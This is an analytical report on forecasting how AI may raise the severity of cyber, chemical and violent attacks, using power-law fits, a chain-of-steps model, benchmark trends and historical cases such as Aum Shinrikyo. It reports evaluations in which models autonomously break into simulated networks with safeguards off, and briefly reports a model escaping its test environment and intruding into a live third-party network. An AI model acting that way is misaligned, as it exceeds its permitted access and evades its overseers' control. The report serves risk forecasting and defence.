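If losses were recorded as rarely for these attacks as in Malavasi and colleagues' data, about eight of the 289 would have a usable figure. If those eight gave an α of 1.74, the uncertainty would be about 0.26 either way, so the share of events reaching 100 times a given size could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. Resampling would not help, because it can only draw from the same eight events.

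The violent cases are harder to extrapolate from. About a dozen known plots have involved chatbots, and in many of them nobody died because the police intervened. A power law fitted to death tolls can't include an event with no deaths, so the method would have to discard these near misses.

For now, there are too few measured cases of AI misuse to fit a curve worth relying on. Malavasi and colleagues mention that some researchers studying rare, severe breaches have replaced historical data with scenarios in which experts judge the worst cases and their likelihood. A reasonable compromise is to borrow the curve from the long records of terrorism and cybercrime, then estimate how much AI changes the number of events, the exponent and the ceiling. This starting point doesn't depend on a handful of AI cases, but it works only for attacks that resemble past ones.

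### Chemical and biological attacks

Clauset and colleagues found only 19 chemical or biological attacks that killed or injured anyone between 1968 and mid-2006, compared with 4,869 attacks with explosives. Counting deaths and injuries together, they estimated the power-law exponent α at 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks and 2.52 for explosives. The lower exponent means that the severity of chemical and biological attacks has a far heavier tail.

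The 1.5 figure is very weakly supported. The 19 attacks have 5,208 recorded casualties, and 5,012 of them come from one entry, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The other 18 attacks average about 11 each. The tail therefore depends mostly on one event, and Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that its casualty figure is too high.

Clauset and Woodard later estimated the chance of a 9/11-sized death toll from each kind of weapon over the 40 years. For chemical and biological weapons it was 2.3%, with a 90% interval from 0 to 8.5%, against 37% for explosives. They explain that chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but their rarity outweighs the heaviness of the tail. These 19 attacks among thousands barely affect a fit that pools every weapon, so the result is essentially a forecast about bombs and guns.

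The low estimate is reliable only if the reasons chemical and biological attacks have been rare still hold. If few people wanted to carry them out, AI might change little, but if few people knew how, AI could remove the constraint that kept the estimate low. Ten times as many attacks with the same mix of sizes would raise the 40-year probability from 2.3% to about 21%, and better weapons would also change that mix. The 19 attacks are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and a curve fitted to them would not predict a jump in attackers' abilities.

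## Testing whether severity rises smoothly with AI capability or jumps

An analyst who fits a curve to past attacks assumes that attackers' abilities stay roughly the same, so forecasting the effects of better AI also requires a model of how attacks succeed. The simplest model treats an attack as a chain of steps. In that model, smooth improvement in AI can still produce a steep, late rise in large attacks.

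### The chain model

Suppose that an attack has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that each succeeds with probability p however the others went. Then:

chance that the attack succeeds = p^n

A simple fraud might have two steps, deceiving the victim and collecting the money. An attack above the mass-harm line might have ten.

| Chance of success at each step | Two-step attack | Ten-step attack | Small successes per large one, with equal attempts |
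|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.1% | 256 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 11% | 6 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.95, small attacks succeed three to four times as often, and large attacks about 600 times as often. Small incidents come first, and the ratio of small to large incidents keeps changing as p rises.

If attackers attempt 1,000 two-step attacks and 20 ten-step attacks each year, and each step succeeds with probability p = 0.5, about 250 small attacks succeed each year and a large one succeeds about once in 51 years. If p rises to 0.8, 640 small attacks and about two large ones succeed each year. An analyst who applied the old ratio to the 640 small attacks would forecast 0.05 large ones, 43 times too few. Forecasts of large attacks scaled up from small ones can therefore be badly wrong even if both have the same causes, as the continuity position holds.

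### A step that AI does not improve

One of the ten steps might succeed only 1% of the time even with AI help, perhaps because it requires physical skill that a chatbot can't supply. If the other nine each succeed 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.13% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 0.63% of the time, and even if AI made the other nine steps certain, it would succeed only 1% of the time. Large attacks would stay rare even as small attacks that skip the hard step became more common.

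If AI then raised the hard step's probability of success from 0.01 to 0.5, with the others at 0.95, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.63% to 32%, a jump like the one the threshold position predicts. The chain model therefore fits both positions, and which one applies depends on whether a step lags far behind the others and whether AI eventually improves it.

A bottleneck lowers each attempt's chance of success, but the protection depends on few people trying. If 100 groups each had a 0.63% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 47%.

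### Retries, uneven steps and shorter chains

The model leaves out retries. If an attacker can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, the chance of completing a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 0.1% to 26%. But repeated tries by an AI system are far from independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the steps of an attack were like this, unlimited retries would raise the chance of completing each step from about 50% to only 67%, and the chance of completing ten steps to under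 2%.

Retrying the whole attack elsewhere works better, because a step that is impossible against one network may be easy against another. A thief with a 0.1% chance per target has a 63% chance of at least one success among 1,000 targets. Someone who wants to hit one particular target can't retry this way, and neither can someone whose failed experiments might be fatal. This objection is therefore much stronger for opportunistic hacking than for weapons.

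The steps of a real attack also differ in their chances of success, which lowers the chance that the whole attack succeeds for a given average. Ten steps that each have a 0.8 chance of success give an 11% chance overall. Nine steps at 0.88 and one at 0.08 have the same average but give 2.5%. An AI system's average test score will therefore overstate its value to an attacker if it is very bad at one necessary step.

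Differences between attackers have the opposite effect. If half of all groups succeed at each step 65% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, the average is again 80%, but the average chance of completing ten steps is 31%. Nearly all successes come from the better half, so a forecaster who models a typical attacker will miss most of the danger.

The most serious objection is that sensible attackers will do the same harm in fewer steps if they can. With p at 0.8, a four-step attack succeeds 41% of the time and a ten-step attack 11%. The thieves who reached thousands of organisations through one supplier had found a way to do great harm in few steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to the severity of financial damage. The objection is weaker for deaths, because an attacker has to reach victims physically or disable something that keeps them alive, though mass shootings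 show that some attacks can kill many people in few steps.

### Jumps and heavy tails

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, makes a more abstract argument linking sudden jumps to heavy-tailed harm. It draws on catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a gradual change can push a system abruptly into a different state. Perrier imagines a control parameter that fluctuates at random, such as computing power or the intensity of attempts to break a model's constraints. The system stays in a safe state and does no harm until the parameter passes a critical value, then moves to a state in which it does great harm.

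Perrier's main claim is that the chance of very large harm is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical value. If so, forecasters should estimate the chance of a crossing, and they can learn little from small losses.

The theorem assumes most of this. It begins by supposing that, for a large harm y:

chance that harm exceeds y = chance that the parameter exceeds the critical value plus an offset

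where the offset shrinks to zero as y grows. The conclusion follows almost immediately. It also leads to a strange result, because the chance of exceeding any amount of harm, however enormous, would never fall below a fixed level. That makes sense only if crossing the threshold can cause unlimited harm.

To get a heavy tail, Perrier switches to assuming that harm increases as the parameter moves further past the threshold. The offset now grows with y, so the two halves of the argument can't describe the same system. Harm then has a heavy tail only if the control parameter already has a suitable one, as Perrier acknowledges. In the paper's working example, the system's state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If harm is proportional to the state, ten times the harm requires going 100 times as far past the threshold, so the mechanism makes extreme harm rarer.

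The equations produce a heavy tail without that assumption in one case, where harm is greatest just past the threshold and smaller beyond it. But it is hard to see why attackers with more capable AI would do less damage.

Perrier uses no data on AI and does not identify the control parameter, so the paper shows only that jumps and heavy tails can occur together under certain conditions. Its advice to find that parameter and track how close it is to the critical value is sounder than its theorem. In the chain model, the parameter is the success rate at the hardest step.

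### Task length

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

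An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Even if the horizon doubles steadily, the system's success rate on long tasks may not appear to rise smoothly. Suppose the system is equally likely in any hour of work to make a mistake that ruins the task. Its chance of completing a task is then 0.5 raised to the power of the task's length divided by the horizon.

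| Months from November 2026 | Horizon if the trend holds | Success at a 2-hour task | Success at a 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 before | 6.75 hours | 81% | 0.003% |
| 3.6 before | 13.5 hours | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 27 hours | 95% | 8% |
| 3.6 after | 54 hours | 97% | 28% |
| 7.2 after | 108 hours | 99% | 53% |

An observer who counted only completed 100-hour tasks would see almost none, and then within a year would see most attempts succeed. The table somewhat exaggerates how steep this rise is, because in the curve METR fits to its data, success falls more gradually with task length than in the table.

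The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

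An apparent jump in AI ability may come from the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a small improvement can take a system from two-minute tasks to 30-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their finding means that forecasters looking for jumps have to check the scale first.

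Progress on real work is slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a similar gap between tasks a computer can score and tasks that need judgement.

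This gap matters less for hacking than for most work. Many steps of a break-in resemble the tasks that AI does best because the intruder gets immediate feedback, such as whether a password works. But choosing a target whose failure would hurt thousands of people takes judgement, as does deciding what to do when something unexpected happens. If AI lags at those steps, they could be the bottleneck, although a person can take them over, as people did in nearly all of the reported intrusions.

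The best evidence for smooth progress comes from ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) found that AI improves mostly gradually across many tasks, rather than in sudden surges on particular ones. On text-based tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030.

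Gradual progress on single tasks can lead to a sudden change in what attackers can finish, because some attacks need many tasks in a row to succeed. If an attack takes ten independent tasks, raising the success rate on each from 60% to 70% raises the chance that all ten succeed from 0.6% to 3%. Raising it from 88% to 97% raises that chance from 28% to 74%.

### Simulated break-ins

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has the most direct evidence on chains of attack steps. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model must complete a sequence of steps to take control. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network with 32 steps. The institute tested seven models on it with a budget of 10 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for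 Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same network in April 2026. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a blog summary of the results, reports that it was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

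These averages allow a rough test of the chain model. If a run ends at the first failed step and every step is equally hard, the average number of steps completed determines p, the chance of completing each step, and p determines how often a model should finish the whole chain.

| Model and test | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Implied success per step | Implied chance of finishing | Runs finished |
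|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 63% | under 1 in a million | none |
| Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | 91% | 5% | none |
| Opus 4.6, April comparison | 16 | 95% | 21% | none |
| Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The model roughly matches the observed pattern of steady gains in steps completed, with no finished runs for a long time and then several. It somewhat overestimates how often runs finish, which would happen if some steps were much harder than others and runs got stuck on them. The evidence for this overestimate is thin, though, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of 46%.

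In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the network in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range that no model had solved before, in three of ten. The institute said that notable jumps do not always require a new model release, so anyone who reassesses the danger only when a developer announces a new model could miss some of them.

The latest results look more like a threshold. Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately build in a way to break in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded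 in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

If one model always fails and the next always succeeds, capability seems to have jumped, but gradual improvement on each step of a long task could produce the same result. If a range had 30 equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 99% would raise the chance of finishing from under 1% to 74%. We can't tell which explanation is right from completion rates alone. Scores for each step would show whether the older model kept failing at the same place.

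The tests also leave out much of what real attackers face. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Range results also don't measure how much damage an attacker could do after taking control of a network.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) asserts that AI-enabled hacking "crossed a critical threshold" in 2026. It cites the Chinese state campaign GTG-1002 and a July incident in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into a third party's live network. The second case was not misuse, because nobody had directed the model to do it. Neither came close to a billion dollars in reported damage. Booz Allen's threshold concerns whether humans or AI do the work, which can change completely while severity stays the same.

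### The rise in autumn 2026

Attacks outside the laboratory rose at about the same time. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

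Japan has the clearest numbers. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose almost eightfold. Investigators think that many of the breaches involved AI. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

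The rise could reflect more intrusions, more severe ones or more reporting. Reporting probably explains some of it. Publicity makes organisations look harder for intruders, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file separate reports, so 830 reports may represent far fewer intrusions. But changes in reporting alone seem unlikely to have produced an eightfold rise within months, and the British and American agencies also describe an increase. A useful check would be whether reports of other kinds of breach, such as lost documents, also rose eightfold. If they did, the cause would be a change in reporting habits.

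Most of the rise is therefore probably a real increase in the number of attacks. In the chain model, if a simple attack already succeeded 25% of the time, better AI could at most quadruple its success rate, to 100%. An eightfold increase in successful attacks would then require more attempts, or a move to attacks that used to almost always fail. More attempts fit the British account better, since persistent attackers with low costs try more often. They also fit the use of cheap open models, because attackers who use them benefit more from lower prices than from the newest abilities.

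None of the three reports describes an attack above the mass-harm threshold, and attacks that use no new methods are weak evidence of a jump in severity. The FBI's warning is the most worrying because it is about which targets attackers choose. A familiar attack on a water or power company could do far more harm than the same attack on a shop, though attackers may target a company without breaking in.

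An autumn without a MOVEit-sized event would be only weak evidence that such events had not become more common. At the rate estimated from past insurance claims, one every 4.2 years, the chance of a three-month period without one is 94%. If such events had become eight times as common, the chance would still be 62%. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.5 in favour of the old rate.

### What would separate a smooth path from a threshold

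The best evidence on whether severity will rise smoothly or jump would be a record of the step at which each attempt failed. If every step of a ten-step attack succeeded 80% of the time, the number of failures would fall gradually from one step to the next, and about 5% of all attempts would stop at the seventh. If the seventh step succeeded only 1% of the time and the others 95%, about 73% of attempts would stop there. A dozen well-documented failures would be enough to tell these patterns apart. Published accounts rarely include this detail. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that its users in Yemen failed to build missiles, but a forecaster would need to know whether several projects had stopped at the same engineering problem.

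If severity rises smoothly, attempts should also fail at later stages of an attack over time. Guru and colleagues provide a baseline from the banned accounts that Anthropic studied. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, data theft and damage to systems, which all come late in an intrusion, made up only 8.7% of the recorded activity, and this pattern stayed stable over the year to March 2026. In the operations that Anthropic reported that September, most attackers had AI carry out or coordinate the work. Those were selected, notable cases, so the comparison is only suggestive. A steady increase in the late-stage share among all banned accounts would be much better evidence of a smooth rise.

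The sizes of successful attacks would also help distinguish a smooth rise from a jump. If severity rises smoothly, losses of $10 million and then $100 million should become more common before losses of several billion do. If it jumps at a threshold, small attacks could multiply for years while mid-sized ones stayed rare. Cyber losses already fill much of this range, which favours a smooth rise for financial damage. AI-assisted attempts to kill people leave a gap, with almost nothing between a shooting and a weapon of mass killing.

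Evaluators should test AI systems often and report success at each step, especially the hardest. In the 100-hour task example, the success rate rose from 0.6% to 53% in less than 11 months. Someone who tested once a year could find a negligible chance of success one year and an even chance the next, and would reasonably but wrongly call the change a jump.

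## Looking for the warning signs that preceded past mass-casualty attacks

The closest thing to a step-by-step record of failed attempts is the history of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, though some counts put the deaths at 14. By then the sect had been trying to kill large numbers of people for five years, mostly without success, and neighbours, journalists and police had noticed some of what it was doing.

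### Five years of attempts

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, drew on interviews with former leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, some of them on death row. The report, a revised Japanese edition of a 2011 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a yoga school that grew into a sect of about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached a coming apocalypse. The sect's crimes gradually became more serious. In 1988 a member accidentally drowned during a religious exercise, and the leaders burned the body to protect the sect's reputation. The next year they strangled a friend of the dead man because he wanted to leave. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

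In February 1990 the sect ran 25 candidates for parliament at a cost of about $7 million, and Asahara won only 1,783 votes. He then ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon. That year they drove trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, releasing large quantities of what they hoped was a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed. In 1993 they tried to spread anthrax and failed again. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the anthrax attempt most likely failed because they never obtained a harmful strain, and that they would have struggled at several later stages even with one. In the chain model, many steps were weak, so help with any one of them would have changed little.

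The sect had more success with chemical weapons. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) describes three sarin attacks within a year. In March 1994 members tried to assassinate the leader of a rival religious group, but their equipment malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. On 27 June they attacked a residential area of Matsumoto, home to three judges who were expected to rule against the sect in a land dispute. This time the equipment worked. The judges survived, but the attack killed seven people by early counts and eight by official ones. The third attack was on Tokyo.

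*Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa et al., 1995) reported that the attack poisoned about 600 people and that hospitals admitted 58. That is close to the mass-harm line, so a forecaster who waited for a successful small attack with sarin would have waited until the sect had nearly reached it.

Danzig and colleagues count six targets that Aum Shinrikyo attacked or tried to attack with biological agents before the Tokyo subway attack, and eleven with chemical ones. The sect learned from its failures. It moved from biological weapons, which never worked, to chemical weapons, which sometimes did, and it repaired the equipment that had failed in March 1994. According to Bleek, Asahara also concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lead groups like his into a dead end.

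Failure had few consequences for the sect because nobody punished it. Accidents didn't stop the work either, which weakens the assumption that the risk of dying in a failed experiment keeps people from trying again. Danzig and colleagues conclude that a group's failures with such weapons should worry observers, because a group that persists may eventually succeed.

They also found that secrecy held the sect back. A small circle of leaders did most of the work, which kept it hidden but cut them off from people with the right skills. A chatbot would ease this problem, because a group can consult it without recruiting anyone, but the conversations would create a new risk of exposure if the developer keeps and checks them.

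### What the police and neighbours saw

Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation at Japan's National Police Agency, published a book about it in 2025, which Nippon.com reviews in *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*. Schreiber (2026), a journalist who was following the sect at the time, has reconstructed what the press knew. Together with Bleek and Danzig and colleagues, they give this sequence:

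| Date | What outsiders saw | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | The Sakamoto family vanished, leaving a sect badge in their home | Police visited the sect 16 days after the murders, when Asahara and some of the killers were in Germany |
| 1993 | Neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling near a sect building | Police took samples but did not test them until after the Tokyo attack |
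| June 1994 | Sarin killed people in Matsumoto | Local police suspected a resident |
| July and August 1994 | Investigators traced purchases of sarin ingredients to a sect front company, and found a mention of sarin in a sect newsletter that predated Matsumoto | The National Police Agency realised that the sect was dangerous |
| September to November 1994 | A complaint described fumes that had killed plants near a sect site | Police collected soil, and on 16 November their laboratory confirmed sarin residue |
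| January 1995 | A national newspaper reported the residue, and a magazine article warned that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to gas | Senior officials kept discussing a raid |
| February 1995 | Sect members abducted a Tokyo notary official, who died | Police set a raid for 22 March |

Until the autumn of 1994, nobody had connected the warning signs. Police in one prefecture were looking for the missing lawyer, police in another were investigating the attack in Matsumoto, and the fumes came from a third. Each sign also had innocent explanations, since people often complain about smells and sects often quarrel with their neighbours.

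In Matsumoto, a machinery salesman named Yoshiyuki Kono called for help at 11:09 p.m. after his wife fell unconscious, and the next call from another victim came 29 minutes later, The Japan Times (2014) reports. The police made Kono their chief suspect, which made them slower to consider other explanations.

Police had assembled the evidence by 16 November, but 124 days passed before the Tokyo attack. They feared for officers who would have to enter a sarin plant, and they needed protective clothing from the military. They also wanted Tokyo's elite investigators, who had no jurisdiction until the sect committed a crime in the capital. The sect struck two days before the planned raid, apparently to create a diversion. Six of its members were serving in the Tokyo police, so the sect may have been tipped off, and a weekly magazine had already reported that police were preparing a major raid.

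Danzig and colleagues warn against judging the police too confidently in hindsight, because even looking back they found it hard to establish what the sect could do and intended to do. That is a good defence of the police in 1990, when the attacks went unnoticed. It is a poor one after November 1994, when the police had evidence of sarin in the soil, which an ordinary dispute between the sect and its neighbours could not explain.

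Police slowed the sect down in the autumn of 1990 by arresting three of its leaders for land fraud, although they did not know about its weapons. The sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. Bleek infers that firm responses to minor crimes may prevent major ones. The case also counts against the separate-actors position, since the same people committed fraud, murder and a chemical attack. But many groups commit fraud and never seek a nerve agent, so land fraud alone would have been a very weak signal. The timing of the Tokyo attack also suggests that pressure can backfire once a group has a weapon.

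### Attacks with different signals

In September 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in The Dalles, Oregon, and made 751 people ill. They wanted to keep enough voters at home to win a county election. Weeks earlier, on 29 August, they had used the same weapon in a smaller attack, serving contaminated water to two hostile county commissioners, who both fell ill. But when the election plan failed, the group gave up instead of escalating. Zanders argues that poisoners of this kind want an immediate result, which may partly explain why they have not caused mass destruction. Aum's leader, by contrast, wanted an apocalypse, so a limited success would not have satisfied him.

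Before September 2001, al-Qaeda had carried out smaller attacks, including the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, which killed more than 200 people. American agencies had noticed parts of the preparation. An FBI agent in Arizona, for example, warned that extremists were training at flight schools. Al-Qaeda had also tried to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan, an effort that *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* (2019) describes as poorly carried out and without results. No biological attack followed. An analyst who saw that failure as a warning sign, as Aum's failures now look in hindsight, would have correctly expected a large attack but wrongly expected it to be biological.

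No known smaller attack preceded the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in late 2001. According to *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, the sender was a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory, though the suspect died before any trial. A person in that position already has the skill and the material, so there may be no clumsy early attempts to notice.

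Islamic State made chemical weapons and used them in a long series of small attacks in Iraq and Syria. None was very large, and they killed few people compared with the group's bombings and shootings. Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, compares the group with Aum and concludes that chemical weapons efforts become more likely when a group has a safe place to work or can switch to a different technology. Two cases can't establish that, but outsiders can at least see whether a group has a safe place to work.

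| Case | Smaller attacks first | Visible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | Yes, with the same kind of weapon | Yes, including sarin residue |
| Rajneesh followers, 1984 | Yes, the poisoning of two officials | The election campaign was visible, but the poisoning plan was not |
| September 11, 2001 | Yes, bombings by the same group | Yes, in fragments that different agencies held |
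| Anthrax letters, 2001 | None known | Little, because the suspect's job already involved anthrax |
| Islamic State's chemical weapons | Yes, but no very large chemical attack followed | Yes, it openly held territory |

Only the anthrax letters had neither kind of sign. The other four cases had at least one, but all five are famous because something happened, so they don't show how often similar signs appear without an attack following. After Aum and the anthrax letters, several senior American politicians and scholars treated the two events as precursors and predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, but none came.

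### Warning behaviours in individuals

A lone attacker has no front companies or foul-smelling buildings, so specialists look at the person's behaviour. The most thoroughly tested checklist for terrorists is the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), developed by the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) explains that an assessor marks each of 18 indicators as present or absent. Ten are longer-term characteristics, such as a grievance or an ideology that justifies violence. The other eight are "warning behaviours" that suggest an attack may be near, and any one of them is supposed to prompt active intervention.

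Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, applied the checklist to Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in October 2018:

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | In the Pittsburgh case |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack | Present for months, but hidden |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause, usually with a decline in work or social life | Present, and visible in his posts |
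| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, an agent of a cause or a successor to earlier attackers | Present, but probably not visible to others |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the plan, often to test oneself | Absent |
| Energy burst | More activity related to the target, usually shortly before an attack | Present, mainly on the morning of the attack |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to do harm | Present, about one minute before |
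| Last resort | Signs that the person feels compelled to act violently, and soon | Present, in the same final post |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand | Absent |

Amman and colleagues found 13 of the 18 indicators (72%), including six of the eight warning behaviours, but this result depends on evidence that investigators gathered after the attack. Bowers deliberately kept his plans secret. Many of the 627 posts he published over ten months on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, were antisemitic, but only the last declared an intent to attack. Fixation was the only one of the six warning behaviours that an outsider could easily have seen in time, and it would not have set him apart from many other users of the site. Amman and colleagues accept that their method differs greatly from judging a case as it unfolds.

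Most of the evidence for TRAP-18 is also retrospective. In a study of 111 lone terrorists in the United States and Europe, at least 77% had shown each of four behaviours: pathway, fixation, identification and leakage. But the study did not compare them with harmless people.

Two smaller studies had comparison groups. One examined 58 American anti-government extremists, 30 of whom had committed violent or dangerous acts. The total score classified 76% of them correctly, compared with 52% if everyone had been labelled violent. The other study compared 33 attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but had been successfully managed, and found significant differences on half of the indicators. The attackers were less likely to have made a direct threat, so the absence of one is not reassuring.

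These results suggest that the checklist helps to rank people who have already come to someone's attention. They don't show that it could find attackers in the general population. Guldimann and Meloy stress that attacks are too rare to predict accurately, and they acknowledge small samples and the risk of bias when developers test their own instrument. More than 30 further studies have appeared since 2021, but Amman and colleagues still list truly prospective research, which would score people before anyone knows the outcome, among the gaps.

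Police stopped the attacker in 44 of the same 111 cases. Planning had been detectable in 93% of those 44 cases, compared with 72% of the 67 completed attacks. The most likely explanation is that police more often catch people whose planning is detectable. If so, studying only foiled plots will make attackers seem more careless than the successful ones are.

### Leakage before mass shootings

Leakage matters more than most warning signs because someone other than the attacker learns of the intent. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of it. It covers 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, each of which killed at least four people. Of these attackers, 79 (46.5%) had told someone they intended to do harm. Only 35, about one in five of all the attackers,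 had specifically mentioned a shooting. The other 44 had threatened violence in general terms.

Twelve of the 13 attackers at primary and secondary schools had leaked their intent, compared with 25 of the 52 at workplaces. About two thirds of the leakers did so in person, and only ten online. They told partners, colleagues, friends and classmates, and very rarely the police. A system that scanned only social media would have missed most of the leakage in this sample, though more leakage may happen online now.

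Peterson and colleagues asked whether attackers leak because they want fame or help. People who had received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, after adjustment for other factors, and people who had been suicidal before the shooting had 3.7 times the odds. They read this as a cry for help and warn that a punitive response could discourage people from speaking. The cry-for-help interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because a person with a counsellor or a worried relative also has more chances to say something that investigators later find. The data come from public records, so they probably miss some leakage.

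The study includes only people who went on to kill, so it leaves open how many others say such things and never act.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that one person in a million is a future attacker, and that a certain sign appears in 50% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.001, or 500, far better than any of these studies could establish. Among a million people:

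- attackers who show the sign = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- other people who show the sign = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- false alarms for each true one = 1,000 / 0.5 = 2,000

The sign is excellent evidence by ordinary standards, but about 1,999 of every 2,000 people who show it are harmless, and half of the attackers don't show it.

One attacker per million people overestimates the rate of mass shooters. Peterson and colleagues studied 170 attackers spread over 54 years, or about three a year, which is one per 100 million people each year in a country of 300 million. If the sign appeared in the same share of people each year, there would be 200,000 false alarms for each true one.

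If TRAP-18 classified 76% of attackers and 76% of harmless people correctly, its likelihood ratio would be about 3, and using it as a second check would cut the 2,000 false alarms to roughly 630. If signs were independent, a second sign as strong as the first would instead cut the 2,000 to four, but only a quarter of attackers would show both. In practice, signs tend to occur together, since a person with an extreme grievance is more likely than others both to rant online and to alarm a relative.

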